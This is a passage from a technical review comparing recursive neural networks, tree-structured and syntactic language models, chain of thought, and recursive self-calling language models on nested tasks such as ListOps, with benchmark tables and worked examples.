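The state-space models did slightly better on the first three tests but failed on the last one. They did somewhat better on logical formulas with 12 operators (59% for S4D and 64% for MEGA), but still far worse than Recursion in Recursion, which got 93%. The film reviews and document pairs are long but evidently don't require a model to follow nesting, since a balanced tree does almost as well.

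The scores in the third column are low for a different reason. These models trained on expressions about as long as those in the test, yet none got more than 64% right. The efficient Beam Tree got 79.5% on the same test after training only on short expressions. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea added short expressions to the long ones, Recursion in Recursion improved to 64.1%, and to 70.43% without its initial layer, while S4D stayed at 59%. Training on short expressions seems to make the structure easier to learn, but only for a network that can use that structure.

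### Cells that suit a balanced tree

Pert and colleagues designed their roughly associative cell, the log-depth recurrent unit, for tasks where the grouping makes no difference. For a left child l and a right child r, and leaving out constant terms, it computes

[u; v] = MLP([l; r])

y = W(V₁(u ⊙ l) + V₂(v ⊙ r))

The MLP is a small feed-forward network whose outputs, u and v, weight the entries of the two children. W, V₁ and V₂ are learned matrices that start as identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so at the start of training the cell adds the two weighted children. Addition is associative, but the cell is only approximately associative because the weights depend on both children. Another small network then transforms the result. If one child is only padding, the cell returns the other.

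This suits regular languages, because combining the effects of neighbouring parts of a string is associative. After training on strings of up to 40 tokens, the cell fell short of a perfect score on only three regular languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets with at most 6, 8 or 12 levels. It scored 98.5%, 98.1% and 96.0% on them. Training on strings of up to 60 tokens raised the six-level score to 100%, and training on strings of up to 100 tokens raised the other two to at least 99.9%. Pert and colleagues found that short strings rarely contain some of the combinations that the network needs for longer ones.

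They also designed languages in which only the first few symbols determine the answer. When the answer depended on four symbols from an alphabet of four, the new cell scored 100%, a simple recurrent network 85.0% and a Transformer with ALiBi 21.3%. In a balanced tree, the first token passes through no more cells than the last.

Associativity alone isn't enough, however. When Pert and colleagues replaced the cell with plain addition, accuracy on a simple arithmetic task fell from 100% to 32.6%. A sum is the same in either order, so it loses information about which part came first.

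ListOps was much harder for all the models in this study. They trained on expressions of up to 40 tokens, with at most three levels and nine arguments per operator. The table gives their accuracy on the longest expressions in each test set.

| Model | 60–80 tokens, depth 3, 9 arguments | 101–200 tokens, depth 3, 14 arguments | 101–200 tokens, depth 5, 9 arguments | 101–200 tokens, depth 5, 14 arguments |
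|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks with a recurrent network inside | 79.2% | 66.4% | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Balanced tree, gated recursive cell | 72.5% | 67.7% | 39.2% | 41.4% |
| Log-depth recurrent unit | 67.8% | 65.2% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| LSTM | 50.0% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 38.9% |
| Transformer, ALiBi | 55.1% | 46.4% | 22.8% | 25.8% |

Every model became less accurate on inputs longer than those in training, even when depth and the number of arguments stayed within the training limits. All the models use fixed trees, so the results show the limits of fixed trees rather than of recursive networks in general. Pert and colleagues did find that the new cell performed better on ListOps when they added a penalty for giving different results under different groupings.

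Gaudreault and Mao (2026), in *Parallel Recursive LSTM*, found a similar pattern with an LSTM-like cell in a balanced tree. They tested it on 15 tasks and counted a task as solved if the best of ten runs averaged at least 90% on strings longer than those in training. Their network solved six, an ordinary LSTM five and a Transformer two. It was almost perfect on all four regular languages but got only 36.4% on arithmetic with nested brackets, where the LSTM got 59.2% and a recurrent network with a stack 96.1%. Gaudreault and Mao point out that a fixed tree may force the network to store a growing number of possibilities until the correct one can be determined.

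### A prediction after every token

Researchers have tested most of these networks as sentence encoders, which turn a whole input into a single vector. That is enough to classify a sentence or evaluate an expression. A language model has to predict each token from the tokens before it, so it needs a vector for the first token, another for the first two, and so on. A Transformer computes all of these in one pass because each position attends only to earlier ones, and every token in the text then provides a training signal. A recursive network that built a new tree for every prefix of a 1,000-token text would need almost 500,000 merges, instead of the 999 needed for a single tree over the whole text.

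Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's efficient Beam Tree can also return a vector for each token. After building the tree, it lets each token attend to the phrases that contain it. This doesn't work for next-token prediction, because those phrases can include the token being predicted. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, a network of this kind scored 76.5%, compared with 76.4% for a similar network without trees.

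Wang, Cingillioglu and Pert (2026), in *Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling*, solved the problem for balanced trees. Their network first builds the tree and keeps all the intermediate results. To predict the last of eight tokens, it needs a vector for the first seven. It already has vectors for tokens 1 to 4 and for tokens 5 and 6, so it merges these two and then merges the result with token 7. It also uses the vector for tokens 1 to 6 to predict token 7, so the predictions share most of their computation. The total number of merges grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number that must happen one after another grows with the logarithm of the length.

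This sharing depends on a fixed tree. In a network whose own scores determine the merges, adding a token can change which pair scores highest, so the tree for seven tokens may not be part of the tree for eight.

The researchers trained networks with the gated recursive cell on three collections of text. The table gives their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

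| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 14.34 | 90.74 | 46.08 |
| Transformer, ALiBi | 13.34 | 85.49 | 34.43 |
| Transformer, sine and cosine | 12.68 | 94.30 | 37.32 |

On the two smaller collections, the recursive network came close to the Transformers. On OpenWebText2, the largest and most varied, its perplexity was 34% higher than that of the ALiBi Transformer, although both had close to 100 million parameters. Wang, Cingillioglu and Pert suggest the fixed tree may be responsible, because it compresses information along set paths, while attention can pick out whichever earlier tokens are relevant. They didn't test this explanation, and they tuned the model only lightly.

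The recursive network handled long texts well. It was trained on 512 tokens at a time, but its perplexity stayed stable up to 2,976 tokens, as did the ALiBi Transformer's. At that length, the recursive network ran about five times faster than the Transformers on WikiText-2. Pert and colleagues' cell had a perplexity of 122.81 on WikiText-2, worse than the gated cell's, so a preference for associative operations doesn't seem to help with ordinary text.

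### Trees that a language model learns from raw text

Other researchers have put recursive composition inside a Transformer. In *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the model either writes the next word or merges the last two items on a stack at each step. After writing "an" and "essay", for example, it can replace them with one vector for the phrase. The Transformer uses this vector when it chooses the next action.

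Earlier models of this kind were very slow to train. Each phrase vector depends on the vectors of smaller phrases, so a computer had to work through the text in order. Hu and colleagues avoided this with a second network, which reads the whole sentence during training, finds a tree and computes vectors for all its phrases. It uses a chart like the CYK algorithm's but leaves out most entries, so the number of steps grows roughly logarithmically with sentence length. The Transformer then receives all the phrase vectors at once. Each vector contains information only from its own words, so it doesn't reveal what comes next. The model trained about 60 times faster than earlier models that learned trees without a parser.

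Hu and colleagues trained tree models about the size of GPT-2 small and medium on 15 billion tokens, along with ordinary GPT-2 models for comparison. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the larger tree model averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.5% for the ordinary medium-sized GPT-2. On summarisation, the two were almost equal.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from composing phrases. In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced every phrase vector with the same placeholder, so the tree determined only where the extra positions went. The average was then about 71.6%, compared with 72.2% for the full model and 71.4% for GPT-2.

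### What composition does to a Transformer

Composition is easier to study when a parser supplies the trees. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) trained 16 versions of a small Transformer that writes a sentence together with its tree and computes a vector for each completed phrase. It compared them with GPT-2 and with a Transformer that writes the same kind of tree as text but has no special way to compose phrases.

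The syntactic tests measure whether a model assigns low probability to words that should be unexpected, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. GPT-2 scored 64.1, the model that only writes trees scored 73.1, and the best version with composition scored 82.4. But all the tree models predicted text less well than GPT-2, with perplexities from 18.11 to 27.21 compared with its 17.31. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because the probability of a sentence is a sum over all its possible trees and the researchers could include only 300.

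These models come closest to a pure recursive network when the words of a completed phrase are hidden and only the phrase's vector is available. Hiding the words usually improved the syntactic scores of models with binary trees, but it made all the models worse at predicting text and at summarising, for which it helps to be able to look up the exact words.

Special attention rules also make these models harder to run efficiently. Zhao and colleagues note that most of them can't readily use FlashAttention, a fast method of computing ordinary attention on graphics processors. At test time, the models also have to keep track of many possible trees for each sentence. In a test with five sentences of 20 tokens each, processing took between 2.6 and 20.8 seconds when the models kept 300 trees at a time.

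### The largest models trained on trees

Nobody has trained a recursive network at the scale of a current large language model. The largest syntax-structured models so far seem to be those in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which have a billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, not counting the symbols for the trees. Most earlier studies used at most 300 million parameters and 15 billion tokens.

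These largest models are ordinary Transformers that write trees as part of the text. In the simpler format, "Cats chase mice" becomes

`(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)`

where S stands for sentence and VP for verb phrase. The other format writes each closing label twice. The extra symbols make a text 2.4 or 3.2 times as long, so the model also does more computation for each word. To check whether this alone was helpful, the researchers trained models on text with one or two meaningless pause symbols after every token, which doubled or tripled its length.

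The table gives average accuracy on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and scores on two syntactic tests, BLiMP and SG. BLiMP tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. SG is the kind of test that Zhao and colleagues used.

| Training text | Average of 11 tests | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Tree, single closing labels | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
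| Tree, double closing labels | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

The best tree model was 2.7 points better than the model trained on plain text, but only 0.08 points better than the one with two pauses. That lead came from a single test with yes-or-no questions, and without that test the pause model was ahead. Most or all of the benefit on the 11 tests therefore seems to come from the extra computation rather than from the trees, though the tree models kept a small lead on both syntactic tests.

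Composition did badly in the same study. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested the full version, which hides the words of completed phrases, in models with 100 million and 500 million parameters. The 500-million-parameter version scored 20.67 on summarisation, compared with 23.11 for a model trained on plain text and 23.59 for the best tree model with ordinary attention. They didn't include full composition among their billion-parameter models.

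Built-in structure may help less at scale partly because a model with enough data can learn much of it from plain text. The BLiMP results fit this explanation. Models trained on about 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news scored about ten points higher with the simpler tree format than with plain text, whether they had 100 million or 500 million parameters. With a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the lead was only two points. The additional data probably reduced the lead, since the fivefold increase in size hadn't, although the new text also covered a much wider range of subjects.

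The trees are also an obstacle. Wang, Tu and colleagues had to parse all the training text and the test questions, and any parser mistakes became part of the data. They trained only on English, and their 11 general tests don't measure performance on expressions longer or more deeply nested than any in training, which recursive networks handle best.

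## Writing out the steps or calling the model on each sub-problem

A pause symbol gives a Transformer extra computation, but every pause is the same token, so the model can't use one to record a result. If it writes intermediate results instead, it can read them back and continue from there. For MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4), it could write:

```
MIN(9, 7) = 7
SUM(4, 5, 7) = 6
MAX(1, 3, 6, 4) = 6
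```

Such a series of written steps is called a chain of thought. Each line needs only one operation, however deep the original expression is. The model runs all its layers to produce each token, then reads that token as input for the next one. A 24-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore have a sequential depth of up to 2,400 layers, and it can write more tokens for a deeper expression.

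Writing out the steps removes the limit imposed by a fixed number of layers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues) cites earlier proofs that a Transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The model still has to pick the next operation, copy its arguments and look up earlier results in a text that keeps growing.

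Writing out the steps also takes time, because the model does the operations one at a time, even when they are on separate branches and could run in parallel.

### Chains longer than those in training

Kraus and colleagues studied whether a model trained on short chains can learn to write longer ones. They extended C-RASP, the language of counting programs, to text generation, and proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought for a problem with a fixed vocabulary, the problem is in TC⁰. Evaluating Boolean formulas is probably outside TC⁰, in which case the theory doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise to longer chains for this task, although a Transformer could in principle write correct ones. On any problem outside TC⁰, the idealised learner keeps failing at some longer test lengths, however long its training chains become.

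Copying text with repeated tokens and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times are obstacles with or without a chain of thought. A suitable format for the chain can avoid them. For example, to find the parity of 1101, the model can alternate E (even) and O (odd), starting with E, until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. Three 1s give E O E O, and the last letter is the answer. The model only has to compare two counts and look at the previous letter.

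Harder problems need two additions. First, Kraus and colleagues gave each position its own label, called a signpost, much like the place letters that helped models add long numbers. Second, they recorded changes instead of values, so the model can work out the current value by counting and doesn't have to find the latest entry. If a stored value starts at 0 and the chain records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the current value is 1. If the supply of labels can grow with the problem, the idealised learner generalises to longer chains for anything a Turing machine can compute.

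They tested these formats on Transformers with 25 million parameters, training on lengths of up to 30 and testing on up to 60. On parity, recording changes worked well at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. In tracking the order of five objects, signposts worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved accuracy further. Signposts also helped considerably with Boolean formulas, but there they followed the order in which to evaluate the parts, so they supplied some of the structure. All these figures come from the best three of seven random seeds, which the researchers chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so ordinary training may be less reliable.

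### Large language models on ListOps

Reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, can do very well on ListOps itself. Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, gave ten language models 1,000 expressions with at most eight operations each, then spread each expression through a story of about 10,000 tokens. SUM(2, 1), for example, becomes a passage in which an engineer records one crate of parts in the morning and two more later, and files the total as "Daily Cell Intake". A later passage compares Daily Cell Intake with four. The story never states that the total is 3, so the model has to work it out and remember that it is the Daily Cell Intake.

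| Model | ListOps | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 49.1% |
| o4-mini | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.7% | 25.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 81.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.2% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.2% |

The first four reasoning models in the table were perfect or nearly perfect on the bare expressions. Grok 3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not, although Pan and Williams write that nearly every reasoning model was. Pan and Williams prohibited prompts that ask for a chain of thought, which may have held back the models that don't reason by default.

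The story contains the same operations as the expression, nested in the same way, so greater depth can't explain the drop. The difficulty is finding the operations and their arguments among irrelevant details, without brackets to mark them. Some of the errors may come from flaws in the stories, because Gemini 2.5 wrote them and language models checked them. Using Gemini 2.5 to write them may also have favoured the two Gemini models.

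All ten models date from the first half of 2025. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on counting problems in which one object depends on another. An example would be counting the ways to choose five books from seven and then arrange them on a shelf. GPT-5.5 was among the most accurate, but longer chains of dependent objects lowered accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about nested expressions, since the problems also require knowledge of counting methods. The researchers also limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short. The results don't show how GPT-5.5 or a later model would do on the ListOps stories.

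### One level of nesting per call

Instead of writing all the steps in one text, a system can call the model separately for each step. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chains of short Python functions. In one example, lamp adds 2 to its input, door adds 3 to lamp's result, and bell adds 1 to door's result. To find bell(4), the model has to work out that lamp(4) is 6 and door(4) is 9, which makes bell(4) 10. The model could generate at most eight tokens, too few to write out the steps. Every list of functions was padded with comments to 26 lines, so a deeper chain didn't make the list longer.

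In the split version, a program first prompted the model for lamp(4). It replaced the line that defines lamp with the model's answer, then prompted the model for door(4), and so on outwards. The table shows the range of accuracies for chains of eight functions.

| Models | One call | One level per call |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models | 1–15% | 43–99% |
| Three OLMo-2 models | 0–3% | 4–6% |

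The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. When each call evaluated one level, Mistral Small still got 70% of chains of 24 functions right. The OLMo-2 models could usually evaluate a single function but did slightly worse when the work was split across calls, even at depth 2, so they probably had trouble using a value from an earlier call.

Making fewer, larger calls didn't help, even though errors multiply across calls. Four models could handle two or three levels in one call with at least 80% accuracy. At depth 8, they scored only 24–51% with calls of that size, compared with 43–99% with one level per call.

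The experiment shows that these models could do each step but couldn't combine eight of them without an intermediate output. Because of the eight-token limit, it doesn't compare separate calls with a chain of thought.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small Transformers from scratch on nested brackets of eight types. At each closing bracket, the model had to identify the type being closed. Strings of every depth had 194 tokens, so this experiment isolates the effect of depth better than Zhiyuan He's grid of Boolean expressions. The next table gives the greatest depth at which a model was entirely right at least half the time.

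| Deepest training examples | Greatest depth solved in one call |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
| 6 | 6–9 |
| 8 | 9–12 |

These ranges cover models with 2 to 12 layers, and the number of layers made no systematic difference. The limit evidently came from the training data. When a program split deeper strings into calls no deeper than the training examples, average success beyond the one-call limit was at least 98.7%, compared with at most 4% for a single call. These success rates are for the 114 of 120 training runs in which the model had learned its training depths well.

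### He's locate-and-replace loop

In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He trained one model, the locator, to find the parts of an expression that are ready to evaluate and another, the replacer, to evaluate them. For each token, the locator estimates the probability that a solvable part ends there. A program cuts the expression after each token that the locator marks. The replacer then rewrites each piece, and the program joins the results for the next round.

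Take `11+10*-0*1*+`, in the postfix notation where `+` is OR, `*` is AND and `-` is NOT. If both models make no mistakes, the rounds are:

| Round | Expression | Solvable parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `11+10*-0*1*+` | `11+` and `10*` |
| 2 | `10-0*1*+` | `0-` |
| 3 | `110*1*+` | `10*` |
| 4 | `101*+` | `01*` |
| 5 | `10+` | `10+` |

The answer is 1. In the second round, the replacer receives `10-` and has to return `11` by copying the first 1 and changing `0-` to 1. This loop resembles Ito and colleagues' looped Transformer, but the model writes an ordinary expression after each round instead of keeping the result in its vectors.

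Both models trained on expressions with at most five levels. At depth 12, the loop got 66.7% of Boolean expressions right, compared with 51.8% for a Transformer that gives the answer directly and 50% for guessing. If a mistake in any of the 12 rounds makes the final answer a random guess, 66.7% corresponds to about 91% accuracy per round. A version that looped without separating the locator from the replacer fell to 0% accuracy by depth 8, so looping alone wasn't enough.

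### A fresh context for each sub-problem

Zhiyuan He's locator has to read the whole remaining expression in every round. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) let a model open a new context that contains only the current sub-problem. Their "recursive model" is an ordinary Transformer that calls itself, whereas a recursive neural network uses a cell to merge vectors.

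A call pauses the current context and starts a new one with the sub-problem. When the model has solved it, a return closes the new context and copies only the answer into the paused one. The model can make further calls while solving a sub-problem, so the paused contexts form a stack.

Calling the model on each sub-problem saves space, because the model only has to attend to the context at the top of the stack. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that the number of computation steps a recursive model can carry out grows exponentially with the size of its active context. A single chain of thought would need an exponentially longer context for the same computation. But the recursive model's stack may become exponentially deep, and the model may solve the same sub-problem many times. Each context must also have room for the input it needs.

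Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set aside this saving and studied whether hiding the rest of the problem changes what a model learns. One of their examples is add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10. As a chain of thought, the calculation looks roughly like this, with square brackets around each call:

```
add(square(double(2)), 1)
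x := [square(double(2))
      x := [double(2)
            x := 2
            return 4]
      return 6]
y := 1
return 7
```

Doubling 2 gives 4, the square of 4 is 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. When the chain-of-thought model writes the 7, it can read everything above it, including the 4. The recursive model makes the same calculation in five stages:

| Context the model reads | What it writes |
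|---|---|
| add(square(double(2)), 1) | x := call square(double(2)) |
| square(double(2)) | x := call double(2) |
| double(2) | x := 2, return 4 |
| square(double(2)), x := 4 | return 6 |
| add(square(double(2)), 1), x := 6 | y := 1, return 7 |

By the last stage, the 4 is gone. The model can only add 6 and 1.

### Why seeing more can hurt

Within the training distribution, seeing the whole trace costs little. Yang and colleagues proved that a chain-of-thought Transformer can work out which calls are still open and ignore everything else. It needs only a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. A standard result then limits how much more data it needs. If a learner picks the simplest rule that fits *n* examples, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

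(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

where *k* is the number of bits needed to describe the correct rule. Describing the rule for whole traces multiplies *k* by at most a constant, apart from a small fixed addition, so enough extra examples can make up for it.

On other problems, the preference for simple rules can cause errors. The whole trace may contain a pattern that lets a shorter rule fit every training example for the wrong reason. Suppose a chain-of-thought model has learned a rule shorter than any correct rule based only on the current context. Yang and colleagues proved that the model must then get some sub-problem right inside a training trace but wrong when it appears alone. Otherwise, the model's rule would also work on the current context alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

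A recursive model can't make this mistake, because it receives the same input whether or not the sub-problem is part of a larger one. But this guarantee covers only contexts that occurred in training, so the model can still get a new sub-problem wrong.

### Longer traces and planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers of about 10 million parameters on expressions built from functions such as add, square and factorial. On new expressions of the same kind, the recursive model became accurate with fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought model matched it when given enough data. They then trained both models on written-out calculations (traces) of at most 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

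| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest traces partly because some of their individual contexts were longer than any in training. Excluding those examples raised its score from 76.4% to 85.0%. In a separate test with calls nested deeper than the training limit of ten, the recursive model stayed accurate while the chain-of-thought model declined steadily.

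The way the models encode positions may explain much of the gap on longer traces. Both models learn a separate vector for each position. The recursive model restarts its position count in each context, while the chain-of-thought model soon reaches positions it has never trained on. Zhang and colleagues shifted every position in public language models by 256, staying within the range the models had trained on. The twelve models with absolute positions lost 13 to 52 percentage points of accuracy on a set of simple tasks, while models with rotary encoding or ALiBi lost almost none. A chain-of-thought model with one of these two encodings might therefore have done better on longer traces.

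The other experiments provide better evidence for shortcuts. Yang and colleagues added a pattern to the training traces that revealed the answer, then broke the pattern in the test. One type of problem had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a longer expression. In training, they chose Y so that the answer always equalled the value of Z. If Z is 3, squaring it twice gives 1 modulo 10, so they set Y to 2 and the answer is 3. A model that reads the whole trace can copy the 3. In the test, Y might be 5, which makes the answer 6.

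The table shows results on 300 test problems for each type of shortcut, including how often the chain-of-thought model gave the answer the shortcut predicts. Sums are modulo 10.

| Shortcut | Recursive model right | Chain of thought right | Chain of thought followed the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the value of Z | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Copy a value from a step whose result is discarded | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
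| Add the first three results inside Z | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Add the last three results inside Z | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Add the positions of results equal to 0 | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Check if the answer is at an even or odd position | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The chain-of-thought model was at least 99.7% accurate on problems that kept the pattern. Its mistakes in the test were mostly those that following the shortcut would produce, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. But the researchers designed these shortcuts so that the recursive model couldn't detect them. In a version where the current context also revealed the value, the recursive model could learn the shortcut too. The experiments don't show how often ordinary reasoning traces contain patterns like these.

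### Who splits the problem

Yang and colleagues trained their models on traces that already contained the calls. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide where to make them. Their system stores a long prompt as a variable in a Python environment and at first gives the model only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and first few words. The model then writes code to examine the text, divide it up and call a language model on the pieces.

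They tested GPT-5 in this system, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the calls. OOLONG requires the model to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare pairs of entries, and CodeQA has questions about collections of code. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no calls | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
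|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Much of the gain on the last two tasks came from keeping the text outside the model's context and examining it with code. On OOLONG, code alone lowered the score, and the improvement came from calling the model on sub-problems. These inputs are long but not deeply nested, so the results don't measure how well a model generalises to deeper nesting.

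A model that can choose its own calls may make too many. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on OOLONG but made the models worse at simply finding a fact in a long text. Unnecessary calls also made the system much slower and used far more tokens.

The methods therefore differ in how much of the structure the model has to find for itself:

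| Method | Who decides how to split the problem |
|---|---|
| One level per call | A program the researchers wrote |
| Signposts for Boolean formulas | The researchers, who number the parts in order of evaluation |
| Locate and replace | The researchers set the procedure, and the locator learns from marked examples |
| Yang and colleagues' recursive model | Training traces show where to make each call |
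| Reasoning models | The model, as it writes |
| Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's system | The model, through the code it writes |
| Beam Tree Cells | The network, which learns only from final answers |

The first four methods get help with the part of the task that is hardest for recursive neural networks with latent trees to learn. This help is easy to provide in ListOps, because the brackets determine the order of evaluation and a short program can follow them. A similar program for Pan and Williams' stories would first have to interpret the text. Yang and colleagues' training traces also include every intermediate result, while Beam Tree Cells are trained only on the answer. The higher accuracy of Yang and colleagues' recursive model compared with chain of thought therefore doesn't show that it would outperform a recursive neural network trained on the same information.
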